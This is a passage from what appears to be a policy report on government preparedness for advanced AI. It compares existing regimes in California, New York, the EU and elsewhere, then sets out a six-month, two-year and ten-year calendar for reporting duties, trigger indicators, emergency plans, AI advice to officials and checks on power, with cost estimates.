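|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Partial | Companies set their own | Incident reports | None | Whistleblower protection |
| New York | Partial, from 2027 | Companies set their own | Incident reports | None | None |
| EU | Partial | Companies set their own | Incident reports | None | Bans on some government uses |
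| White House accord | Voluntary auditors | None | None | None | None |
| US–China agreements | None | None | Incident channel | None | Human control of nuclear weapons |

None of them sets a public trigger for action or helps officials use AI advice. The lack of visibility is the easiest gap to fix, because legislators could require companies to add a few monthly figures to reports they already have to write.

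### A calendar

Suppose a government starts work in January 2027. The table shows what it could finish with steady political support.

| Measure | Six months (mid-2027) | Two years (end of 2028) | Ten years (end of 2036) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Voluntary monthly figures from the leading companies | A legal duty to report, with inspectors in place | Inspections that rival countries accept |
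| Trigger points | An expert panel and provisional indicators | Tested indicators, with legal powers attached | Triggers shared with rivals |
| Emergency plans | A contact list, one plan and one rehearsal | Several rehearsed plans and a law on emergency powers | Joint plans with rivals |
| AI advice | Trials on tasks that officials can check | Two approved models on secure computers, with trained users | A civil service with long experience of AI advice |
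| Checks on power | AI access for legislature, courts and auditors | Published instructions and independent audits for government AI | Constitutional limits, where needed |
| Space and digital minds | Negotiating positions and draft rules | National rules with review dates | A new space treaty |

If the guesses above are right, the five measures would cost about $130 million a year, or roughly 40 cents per American. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Legislators' time and people who understand both AI and government are much scarcer.

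If the interval started in January 2030, everything in the first two columns would be ready. The ten-year work would finish seven years into the interval, too late for the short and five-year cases. Governments should therefore make simple versions of the ten-year agreements early, such as a shared definition of an AI emergency, instead of waiting for a complete treaty.

If the interval started in January 2028, only the six-month work would be finished. The government should then put the reporting duty and the limits on emergency powers first in its legislative programme. Officials can improvise a plan or borrow an AI model during a crisis, but they can't recover months of missing data, and a leader who has just gained emergency powers has little reason to accept new limits on them.
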